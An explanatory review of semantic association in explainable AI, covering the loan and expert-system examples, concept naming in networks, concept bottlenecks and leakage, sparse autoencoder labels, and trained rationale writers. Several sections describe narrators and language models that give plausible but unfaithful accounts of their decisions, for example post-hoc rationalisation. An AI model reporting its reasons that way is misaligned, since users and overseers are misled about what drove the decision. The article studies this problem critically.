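# Semantic association as an explanation technique: teaching AI systems to narrate individual decisions

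## What it means to narrate a decision

Semantic association is a technique for explaining an individual decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Such a system computes with numbers, most of which have no name that a person would recognise. Semantic association links some of them to words or concepts people understand, so that the system can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "this loan application failed because of missed payments" or "this photograph shows a spider because the animal has eight legs". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, lists the idea first among ways to make a model explainable. However, a sentence can sound like a good reason but have little to do with the computation behind the decision.

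### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at the address

Each quantity is in simple units, and the lender approves any applicant who scores 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 1, two missed payments and one year at her address scores 2 − 6 + 1 = −3, so the lender refuses her.

The formula is the decision model, which makes the decision. The semantic association is the link between a number in the formula and a word, such as the label "income" or "missed payments" that somebody at the lender gave to a column. The narrator is the component that writes the explanation, which is called the narrative. It may be a separate program or the decision model itself, as when a user asks a language model why it gave an answer. Each part can go wrong on its own. If the column labelled "missed payments" also counts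 payments that came a day late, the formula and the narrator can both work as designed and the applicant still gets a false impression. Making the association took little work here because the inputs came with names. The numbers inside a large neural network have no such labels, so somebody has to find or build the links.

Both "because of two missed payments" and "because your income is too low" have some basis as narratives of this refusal. The first looks more accurate because the missed payments took six points off the score, while income added two. But with an income of 2.5, the score would have been 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, and the lender would have approved the loan. One missed payment fewer or three more years at the address would also have brought the score to 0.

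Even with a formal definition of cause, a narrator may have to choose among several true answers. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, gives an informal version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if the facts and the outcome both hold, if some other values of those facts would have prevented the outcome, and if the set contains nothing irrelevant. By that test, the income of 1, the two missed payments and the single year at the address are each a cause of the refusal.

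People usually choose an explanation by comparison. Miller reports the view that someone who asks "why P?" nearly always means "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, often unspoken, is the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The explanation for the refused applicant also depends on the foil. The table shows how many points each feature adds or takes away when the lender compares her with three different people.

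| Compared with | That person's score | Income | Missed payments | Years at the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with 0 for everything | 0 | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Someone just like her with no missed payments | 3 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Someone with income 3, one missed payment, two years | 5 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

Compared with the person in the last row, income is the largest single reason for her lower score, so "Your income is too low" is the better short answer to why the lender approved him and refused her. Which narrative gives the reason depends on the foil, the case she is compared with.

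Fixing the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, makes the narrator's job smaller. As *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, one can answer a contrastive question by knowing only where the two cases differ, not every cause. But a system may have trouble finding out which foil the questioner means. The narrator also still has to choose which differences to mention. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods and explains that an animal is a spider rather than a beetle because it has eight legs, not six. In his table of features, the two also differ in their eyes and wings, which the answer leaves out.

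A related idea is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that people often confuse it with the contrastive explanation, which describes the difference between two outcomes. For the loan, the smallest change could be one missed payment, 1.5 units of income or three years, depending on how one weighs a unit of each. The applicant might care more about which of these she can change, since she can look for a better-paid job but cannot go back and make a payment on time.

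### Explaining, describing and justifying

A narrative explains a single decision. The statement "Each missed payment lowers the score as much as one and a half units of income raises it" describes the whole model and is true of every applicant, so on its own it does not tell one applicant why the lender refused her. *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) calls explanations of single decisions "narrow" and finds that the vast majority of applications in the field produced them.

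A narrative also doesn't show that the decision was right. Justifying a deduction of three points for a missed payment, rather than one, would involve default records, fairness and perhaps the law, none of which appears in the formula. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) places justification at the level of the model and everyone it might affect. It gives developers and authorities the job of showing reliability, because an ordinary applicant lacks the statistical training to check it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise separates factual explanations from normative ones, and notes that scores for how much each input contributed, such as those from the SHAP method, do not amount to a legal or ethical justification. If the formula took off three points for the applicant's place of birth, a narrative could report this accurately,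 but the decision would still be indefensible.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. "Because you live in a poor district" might convince many refused applicants, though the lender's formula doesn't use district. "Because you have lived at your address for one year rather than four" is correct but would strike most people as absurd.

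Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. Its training rewards it for producing what a person would write, which favors plausibility over faithfulness and doesn't guarantee that the explanations are faithful. They then imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, presumably worse than an implausible one that the judge would ignore.

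Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking readers to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because readers who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, but would still learn nothing from them about how the model reached its answer.

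What counts as a model's "reasoning process" is harder to pin down. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only three assumptions behind the tests then in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

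The loan formula satisfies the assumption of independent contributions exactly, since a missed payment subtracts three points whatever the applicant's income. We cannot expect a neural network to satisfy it. The assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning is doubtful even for the loan, because a lender could match the formula's decisions by looking up every applicant in an enormous table of answers, without adding up any points.

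They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it disagrees with the model. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, which can be as small as a single input. "Because of two missed payments" is somewhat faithful, and "Your missed payments took off six points, and your income and your year at the address added back only three" is more faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses these definitions, including the degrees of faithfulness, and adds the condition that a check on an explanation must be one the explanation could fail. On the same grounds, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a language model that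 writes a convincing rationale should get credit for writing rationales, which can be useful, but not for explaining the decision.

### Programs that replayed their rules

Faithfulness was less of a problem for expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, and lists what it has already established about the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen. It then gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8)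 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types HOW and the number of an established fact, MYCIN shows the rules behind that fact or the doctor's earlier answer. It could do this because it kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried.

The program's English came from a semantic association that people had made by hand. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the program at first displayed its current rule in the programming language LISP to help with debugging, until the research group saw that physicians could use the same display in English. The programmers had written all the rules from a library of 60 basic elements. They gave each element an English template with blanks, so the program could translate any rule, including new ones.

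MYCIN's replies were close to faithful by construction, since each one translated the rule in use, but they explained little. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not explain that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had put that into the rule base. And when a student wondered why MYCIN considered one hypothesis before another, the true answer was sometimes just the order in which someone had typed in the rules.

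Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that such a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, with its own process for reorganising the actual line of reasoning and bringing in other knowledge of the subject. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, wrote that if the program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute a more understandable one. He thought human experts do much the same when they fill gaps in their memory from textbook knowledge. The user may then learn a sound route to the conclusion that the program never took. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes "introspective" explanations from "post-hoc rationalisation", which comes from a separate module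 or an outside observer, and judges that most current systems produce the latter.

### People who explain themselves

Wick's comparison with human experts is less reassuring if people misreport how they make decisions, and *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected evidence that they often do. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer ("Tide" for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall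 nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason may apply a theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than consult any memory of how they decided. In one study, students read an extract from a John Updike novel with or without certain descriptive passages, which made no detectable difference to its emotional impact. Readers who had seen the passages mostly said that they had increased the impact, but readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the first group gained no advantage from having read them. On this account, people's reports are correct when the real cause is also an obvious one, which may be why people still ask for reasons. The evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations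 in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Psychologists have argued ever since about how general the failure is.

Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, applied the finding to machines in a speech in Sydney on June 22, 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports him saying that people decide first and make up an explanation when someone asks, and that machine learning might end up in the same place, with one system trained to get an answer and a second trained to explain it. Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) placed the speech in a wider argument over whether highly capable machines should have to explain themselves. In Norvig's example, also about a loan, an applicant who is told she lacked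 collateral cannot tell from that explanation whether the real reason was the colour of her skin. He thought explanations were worth having but wanted a check on them, so he proposed looking at a large number of decisions, which can reveal a bias that no single explanation would.

That is a good way to find out whether a lender discriminates, but it is less useful to an applicant who wants to know why her own application was rejected. The parallel with people is also incomplete, because nobody can show the same shopper the same stockings again, in a different order and with no memory of the first time. But anyone with access to the lender's formula can set the income to 2.5 and run it again. The reasons are much harder to read off a large neural network's arithmetic, but rerunning the network on a changed input is still easy, so researchers can test whether a particular narrator rationalises.

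## Attaching named concepts to the inside of a network

A narrator is less able to rationalise if it builds its explanation from the numbers that produced the decision. In the loan formula, those numbers already had names. A system that classifies photographs or videos starts from pixels, and "because pixel 40,112 was bright" doesn't help people understand its decision. Researchers have therefore tried to name quantities that the system computes between the pixels and its answer.

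### Recounting a video

In an early version of this approach, *Multimedia Event Recounting with Concept Based Representation*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2012) asked why a system recognises a home video as a particular event. They described each video by the concepts in it and trained a classifier on those descriptions. They report that their method recovers exactly how much each concept contributed to the classification, and that it works for any classifier whose score is a sum of separate terms. They tested it on 15 kinds of event in thousands of YouTube-like videos.

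Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *SRI-Sarnoff AURORA at TRECVID 2014*, give the formulas for a later system, AURORA, which the research institute SRI International and its partners entered in an annual video-search evaluation. Separate detectors look for objects, actions and scenes in single frames and short stretches of video. AURORA keeps the highest score that each detector gives anywhere in the video, so the video becomes a list of numbers, such as 0.6 for "bride". A support vector machine, a classifier that compares a new case with stored training examples, turns the list into a score for the event:

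score = Σ_d h_d + b, where h_d = Σ_s α_s × min(x_d^s, x_d)

Here x_d is the new video's number for concept d, x_d^s is the same number for stored example s, α_s is the positive or negative weight of that example, and b is a constant. Suppose AURORA had stored one wedding, with 0.9 for "bride" and a weight of 2, and one birthday party, with 0.2 for "bride" and a weight of −1. For a new video with 0.6, "bride" contributes 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. The contributions of all the concepts, plus the constant, add up to the score, so the system can rank the contributions and list the largest as its evidence. It can also show the moments in the video that produced them. David Gunning, who managed DARPA's later programme on explainable AI, illustrated the idea in his slides with a video that AURORA had classified as a wedding and the frames it offered as evidence.

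The sum is exact, but it starts from the detectors' output, and detectors make mistakes. *ISOMER*, which came first in the 2013 recounting evaluation, needed several filtering strategies to cope with noisy detectors. Another problem was that AURORA's final decision, at least when it had a hundred example videos to learn from, came from an ensemble that combined the scores of many classifiers, including ones based on motion, colour and features from deep networks. Cheng and colleagues found the deep features good for detecting events but unsuitable for recounting them, since a single feature meant little. In their analysis of the event "parade", motion and colour contributed most to the final classification. A list such as "flags, marching, crowd" could therefore describe the concept classifier correctly and still leave out most of what determined the final decision.

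*Sri-Sarnoff Aurora System At Trecvid 2012* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2012) describes the system's results on one test, "MER-to-Event", as very good. In that test, judges tried to name the event from the recounting alone. Anybody could pass it by writing "bride, cake, vows" under every wedding video without looking inside the classifier, so the test could not show whether a recounting reflected how the classifier reached its decision.

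### DARPA's programme

DARPA's 2016 call cited the work of Yu and colleagues among techniques for associating concepts with the nodes of a deep network. The comparison is loose, because AURORA's developers chose their concepts and trained detectors for them, whereas nobody decides in advance what a hidden node in an ordinary network will respond to. Gunning gives labelling the nodes as the first of his strategies in an AFCEA interview, *AI, Please Explain Yourself*. He says researchers had found nodes containing reusable concepts, such as a dog's tail or a door, which a network then puts together like a puzzle.

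Gunning's slides list the steps under the heading "Learning Semantic Associations". Developers would train the network to link attributes with hidden nodes, then link the labelled nodes to known ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and the relations between them, for instance that a veil is a kind of clothing. For prominent nodes without a label, the system would generate examples of what activated them so that someone could name them.

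*Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (2024) addresses the ontology step with concept induction, which uses formal logic to search an ontology for a description that fits the images that activate a neuron but not the others. The paper objects to hand-picked lists of concepts, which may omit the right one, and to explaining one black box with another. Logical reasoning at least lets a person follow how a neuron got its label.

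*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the projects of the programme's 11 development teams, which began work in May 2017. The project closest to narration is CAMEL, from Charles River Analytics. CAMEL probes a network to find how it represents user-defined concepts. It then experiments by systematically including or removing each concept, builds a causal model of the effects, and writes a narrative that explains the main ones to the user. The experiments matter because a network can represent a concept without using it for the decision at hand.

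Gunning and Aha wrote that an explanation's effectiveness must be assessed by how it helps people. Their measures were user satisfaction, understanding of the system, task performance and appropriate trust. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's 2021 presentation of the results, Turek reports 12,700 participants in the user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. None of Turek's takeaways from the four-year programme concerns faithfulness, meaning how often an explanation matched the computation.

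### Naming a unit by what it responds to

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned the naming of hidden units into a measurement in *Network Dissection*. A unit in an image network produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image, so one can see where in a picture it is active. They compared those places with a collection of images in which people had marked the regions belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The procedure for each unit is:

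1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation grid to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For every concept, compute the overlap between the marked regions M and the labelled regions L, over all images together: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
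5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest overlap, provided it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 3,000 pixels "dog", and 400 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 400 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 400), or 0.11, so the unit is classed as a dog detector even though 600 of its active pixels are not on a dog. With the same totals, a unit would pass the threshold with 154 shared pixels, when about 85% of its active pixels are not on a dog. A narrator that mentions a dog whenever such a unit is active will often mention one that isn't there.

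Even an accurate name describes only what activates a unit. Testing whether the network uses that unit requires an intervention, such as switching it off. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in a scene-recognition network in *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*. When they removed the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which had labels such as snow and mountain top, accuracy on that class fell from about 81% to 64%, on a balanced test where guessing would score 50%. The network therefore did rely on units with sensible names. But accuracy stayed above chance, so the network also used information from outside those four units, and an average over many photographs doesn't show how it classified any one of them.

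### Directions instead of units

A concept may also be spread over many units. If "striped" slightly raises the activation of two units, neither will look much like a stripe detector, but together they identify stripes well. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore attached concept names to directions in activation space, which they called concept activation vectors.

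To find the direction for "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector. If a is the layer's activation for one image and F(a) is the network's score for "zebra" given that activation, the sensitivity of the score to stripes is

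S = ∇F(a) · v

which is the rate at which the score changes as one moves the activation a small step along v. With two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "striped" would raise the zebra score. Kim and colleagues then compute the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Since a linear classifier will find some direction even between two random piles of pictures, they repeat the exercise with random piles and keep only the concepts whose results differ significantly.

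They checked the method on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They printed captions onto training images, varied the proportion of wrong captions, and tested each network on images without captions to measure how much it relied on them. The concept scores closely tracked that reliance. People given saliency maps instead, which highlight the important pixels, identified the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

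However, a narrator has to be careful with S, because it measures how adding more of a concept would change the score, not how much the concept contributed to it. A photograph of a plain brown horse may have a high sensitivity to stripes, since adding them would make it look much more like a zebra, but "because it has stripes" would be false. In a picture of an obvious zebra, S can be close to zero because the score has levelled off and more stripes would not raise it. To write "because of the stripes", the narrator also needs to know that the stripes were there and what the score would have been without them. The direction v may also represent something besides stripes. If most of the striped examples were animals, it will point partly towards animals.

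### Making the decision pass through the concepts

All of these methods look for concepts in a network after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts in. One part of the network, g, maps the input x to a list of concept scores c = g(x), and a second part, f, sees only those scores when it makes the decision y = f(c). Developers can train g on concept labels first and f afterwards, or train both together by minimising

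error on the decision + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. One of their tasks was to identify bird species through 112 concepts such as wing colour. The jointly trained bottleneck got about 20% of the birds wrong, against 17 or 18% for an ordinary network, so the concepts cost little accuracy. A person could also correct a wrong concept score and let f decide again.

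The event recounting example shows how such a model produces a narrative. Suppose a bottleneck gives a video the scores below, the second part of the model computes a weighted sum of them, and the system outputs "wedding" if the sum is above 1.5.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bride | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Cake | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Crowd | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 2.86 |

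The template "The system classified this video as a wedding mainly because it detected ___" is filled in with the concept that contributed most, here "a bride". No language model chooses the reason, so none can embellish it. Developers often describe such a narrative as faithful by construction, and this is accurate within the second part of the model. If we set the bride score to 0, the total falls to 1.06 and the system no longer answers "wedding". If we set the cake score to 0 instead, the total is 1.96, which is still enough for that answer.

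The ranking depends on the comparison, as it did for the loan. If the comparison were a birthday party that scored 0.5 for "bride", because of a white dress, and 0 for "cake", the cake would be the larger reason. If f is a second neural network rather than a weighted sum, there may be no unique way to divide its answer among the concepts.

A more serious gap lies in the first part of the model. The guarantee covers the score of 0.9 and how the model used it, but not whether the score measures "bride". The detector learned that concept from examples, and it may have learned to look for white dresses or church interiors instead. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept scores back to the pixels that influenced them and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. Their tracing methods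 have weaknesses, but the result is a reason not to assume that a concept's name is accurate just because its score is usually right.

### Leakage

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the crowd detector gives 0.82 for a video of wedding guests and 0.78 for one of football supporters. Anyone would read both scores as "there is a crowd". But if the second part of the model multiplies the score by 50 and subtracts 40, the wedding gets +1 and the football match gets −1. The model has used a difference of 0.04 in the crowd score to tell the two events apart. The narrative "because there was a crowd" correctly reports the largest contribution, but it is useless as a reason because both videos have a crowd.

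In terms of information theory, a bottleneck leaks if the scores ĉ still help to predict the answer y when one already knows the true concepts c:

I(ĉ; y | c) > 0

Joint training encourages the detectors' scores to carry information beyond the named concepts, because useful extra information lowers the error on the decision. Training the detectors first, on the concept labels alone, does not prevent this. Their scores still vary with other features of the image, and the second part of the network can learn to use that variation.

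Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. In one experiment, a model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". For any other digit, both concepts are absent and give no clue to whether it is odd. The model still did clearly better than chance on such digits by using small differences between scores that should all have meant "no". The researchers concluded that the obvious remedies do not fully work and that leakage makes the interpretation of the final prediction misleading.

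The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. In the football example, both crowd scores then become 1 and the trick stops working. Rounding reduces accuracy, particularly when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the rounding and tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their model predicts the concepts one after another, so that each can depend on the ones before it, and adds a side channel for whatever the concepts miss. The extra information is now in a separate channel instead of hidden in the concept scores, but the decision no longer depends on named concepts alone. If the side channel contributed 2.0 to a wedding score and the bride 1.8, a narrator that mentioned only the bride would omit the larger contribution.

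In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed one score for information about the answer that leaks into the concepts and another for information about one concept that leaks into another. These scores predicted how a model would behave when someone corrected its concepts. Leakage can make an accurate correction produce a wrong answer. When someone confirms that the football match has a crowd by changing 0.78 to 1, the output rises to +10 and the model classifies the match as a wedding. The researchers also found substantial leakage, whatever settings they used, in concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one.

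*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the fault to the training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. The paper adds a penalty for any information in a component beyond what its concept requires. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that on inputs unlike the training data, leaked information can spoil a model's answer even after an expert has corrected its concepts. The model it proposes keeps the leaked information but learns to use it only where the input looks familiar. This may well be the better design for accuracy, but it is worse for a narrator because some decisions will rest partly on information that no named concept covers.

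### Automatic labels for the features of language models

Concept bottlenecks need a list of concepts and thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has such a list for everything a large language model deals with. Here researchers go back to finding the concepts after training, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation a as a combination of a few items from a very large stock:

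f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each d is a direction in activation space, and each f is the strength of one feature, which is zero for most inputs. A common form of training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they forced it to a high value, the model began to call itself the bridge.

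Since there can be millions of features, language models also write the labels. One model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes what they have in common. To score the label, another model uses only that label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for single neurons rather than autoencoder features. Of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) got a label that scored 0.8 or better. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested.

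Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that autoencoder features are much easier to label than neurons. The labels still have a systematic gap, because the labelling model is given the text that activates a feature but not the feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that these labels often miss that effect, and that adding information about which words the feature makes more likely produces better labels. The effect matters more for a narrator, since "because" is a claim about what the feature did. Li and colleagues (2025) have also trained models to describe their own features.

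An inactive feature is also hard to interpret. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that features that seem to mean "this word begins with S" fail to activate on some S words, such as "short", because a feature specific to that word encodes the first letter instead. A narrator that relied on the inactive feature to report "the model did not notice the first letter" would be wrong.

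*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic labels for autoencoder features scored about as well on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, as on trained models. Text has regularities, and a random network preserves some of them. A good score therefore means that the label predicts when the feature is active. It isn't evidence that the feature is part of anything the model learned to compute, or that it affected a particular decision.

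The autoencoder also misses part of the activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. A narrator can still estimate contributions as it did for the wedding, by multiplying each feature's strength by its effect on the output, but it must allow for an unlabeled remainder. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only that starting point. Autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them,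 so two narrators could explain the same decision by the same model with largely different vocabularies.

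## Training a system to write reasons

A developer who cannot name a network's internal quantities can instead train a narrator on reasons that people have written. Each training case has an input, the right decision and a human rationale, for example a photograph, the label "cardinal" and the sentence "it has a red beak". After enough examples, the narrator can write a similar sentence about a new photograph. The network learns the semantic association between pixels and words as a whole, so nobody has to label its individual units.

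The main designs differ in when the system writes the reason. Most systems decide first and then explain, so the written reason cannot have influenced the decision. Others produce the decision and the reason together, or write the reason first and base the decision on it.

### Deciding first

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a narrator for a classifier that recognises 200 species of North American birds. They had 11,788 photographs with five sentences each, but the people who wrote the sentences had only described the birds. A narrator that imitates such descriptions may write "this is a large bird with a white neck", which fits several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for naming features that set the species apart. In effect, training minimises

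−log p(s | x, y) − λ × q(y | s′)

The first term is small when the narrator gives a high probability to the human sentence s, given the photograph x and the species y. In the second term, s′ is a sentence written by the narrator, and q is the probability that a separate classifier gives to the right species after reading only s′. Suppose the classifier gives the bronzed cowbird a probability of 0.05 after reading "a black bird with a pointed beak", which fits many species, and 0.4 after reading "a black bird with a red eye". The reward for the second sentence is then eight times as large.

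The sentences became more specific. The sentence classifier identified the species from 59% of them, against 22% for an ordinary captioning model, although the narrator's training had used that same classifier. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the sentences of five systems for 91 photographs. The full system came first with an average rank of 2.78, where random ordering would give 3. A version that received only the species, and wrote one fixed sentence for each, came second at 2.92. The captioning model, which received the photograph but not the species, averaged 3.11. A narrator can apparently produce a fairly good reason from the species label alone. When the researchers gave the full system photographs of other species with the label "painted bunting", it mentioned colours that were not in the pictures.

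In *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected the reasons that the bird data lacked. For photographs of people doing 397 activities, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", with the correct activity filled in. Others explained the answers to questions such as "Is this a healthy meal?". The two collections contain almost 96,000 explanations. The system first chooses an answer, and then a second part uses the image, question and answer to highlight a region of the image and write a sentence. Judges rated 45% of its sentences about questions, and 38% of those about activities, at least as good as a person's. When the researchers trained the same system on descriptions instead of explanations, the figures were 35% and 23%.

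Both parts of this system use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each region of the image contributes to the next step. Park and colleagues compared these weights with regions that people had marked as evidence. For activities, the correlation was 0.39 for the explaining part and 0.01 for the answering part. They report this as a success because training on reasons had taught the system to point to the right evidence. However, a user who sees the highlighted region next to "because he is pushing a lawn mower" may think the system relied on that region to reach its answer, but the two sets of weights differ. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that a model may attend to different evidence when it makes a decision and when it justifies it. It proposes showing maps of both sets of weights so that users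 can compare them.

When people could see the right answer but not the system's, the explanations also helped them guess whether the system had answered correctly. Their accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70% for questions and from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities. These gains are less impressive than they look because the narrator has access to the system's answer and can reveal it. If a man is mowing a lawn and the explanation refers to a vacuum cleaner, people can tell that the system was wrong without learning why.

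Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to make the narrator look where the decision model looks. Their decision model is a controller that predicts a car's acceleration and changes of course from video. For the reasons, annotators watched 77 hours of people driving, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and wrote down what the driver did and why. The researchers then compared three narrators. One had its own attention, another reused the controller's attention directly, and a third had its own but paid a penalty for departing from the controller's:

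penalty = λ Σ_i c_i × log(c_i / n_i)

Here c_i is the controller's attention to region i and n_i is the narrator's. If the controller gives 0.9 of its attention to the car ahead and 0.1 to a road sign, the penalty is 0.37λ for a narrator that divides its attention equally between them and 1.76λ for one that gives 0.1 to the car and 0.9 to the sign.

In one example, the controller attended to a car ahead. The two aligned narrators wrote that this car was moving slowly, while the unaligned one did not mention it and wrote that the vehicle was turning right. But over 250 clips, judges accepted 165 explanations from the narrator with the penalty, 160 from the unaligned one and 156 from the one that reused the controller's attention. A difference of five clips is too small to show much. Because the judges were rating plausibility, alignment could have made the narratives more faithful without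 raising the scores. Kim and colleagues note that nobody can supply the controller's true reasons as training data. Their narrator was trained on onlookers' guesses about human drivers' reasons, then used to explain a neural network.

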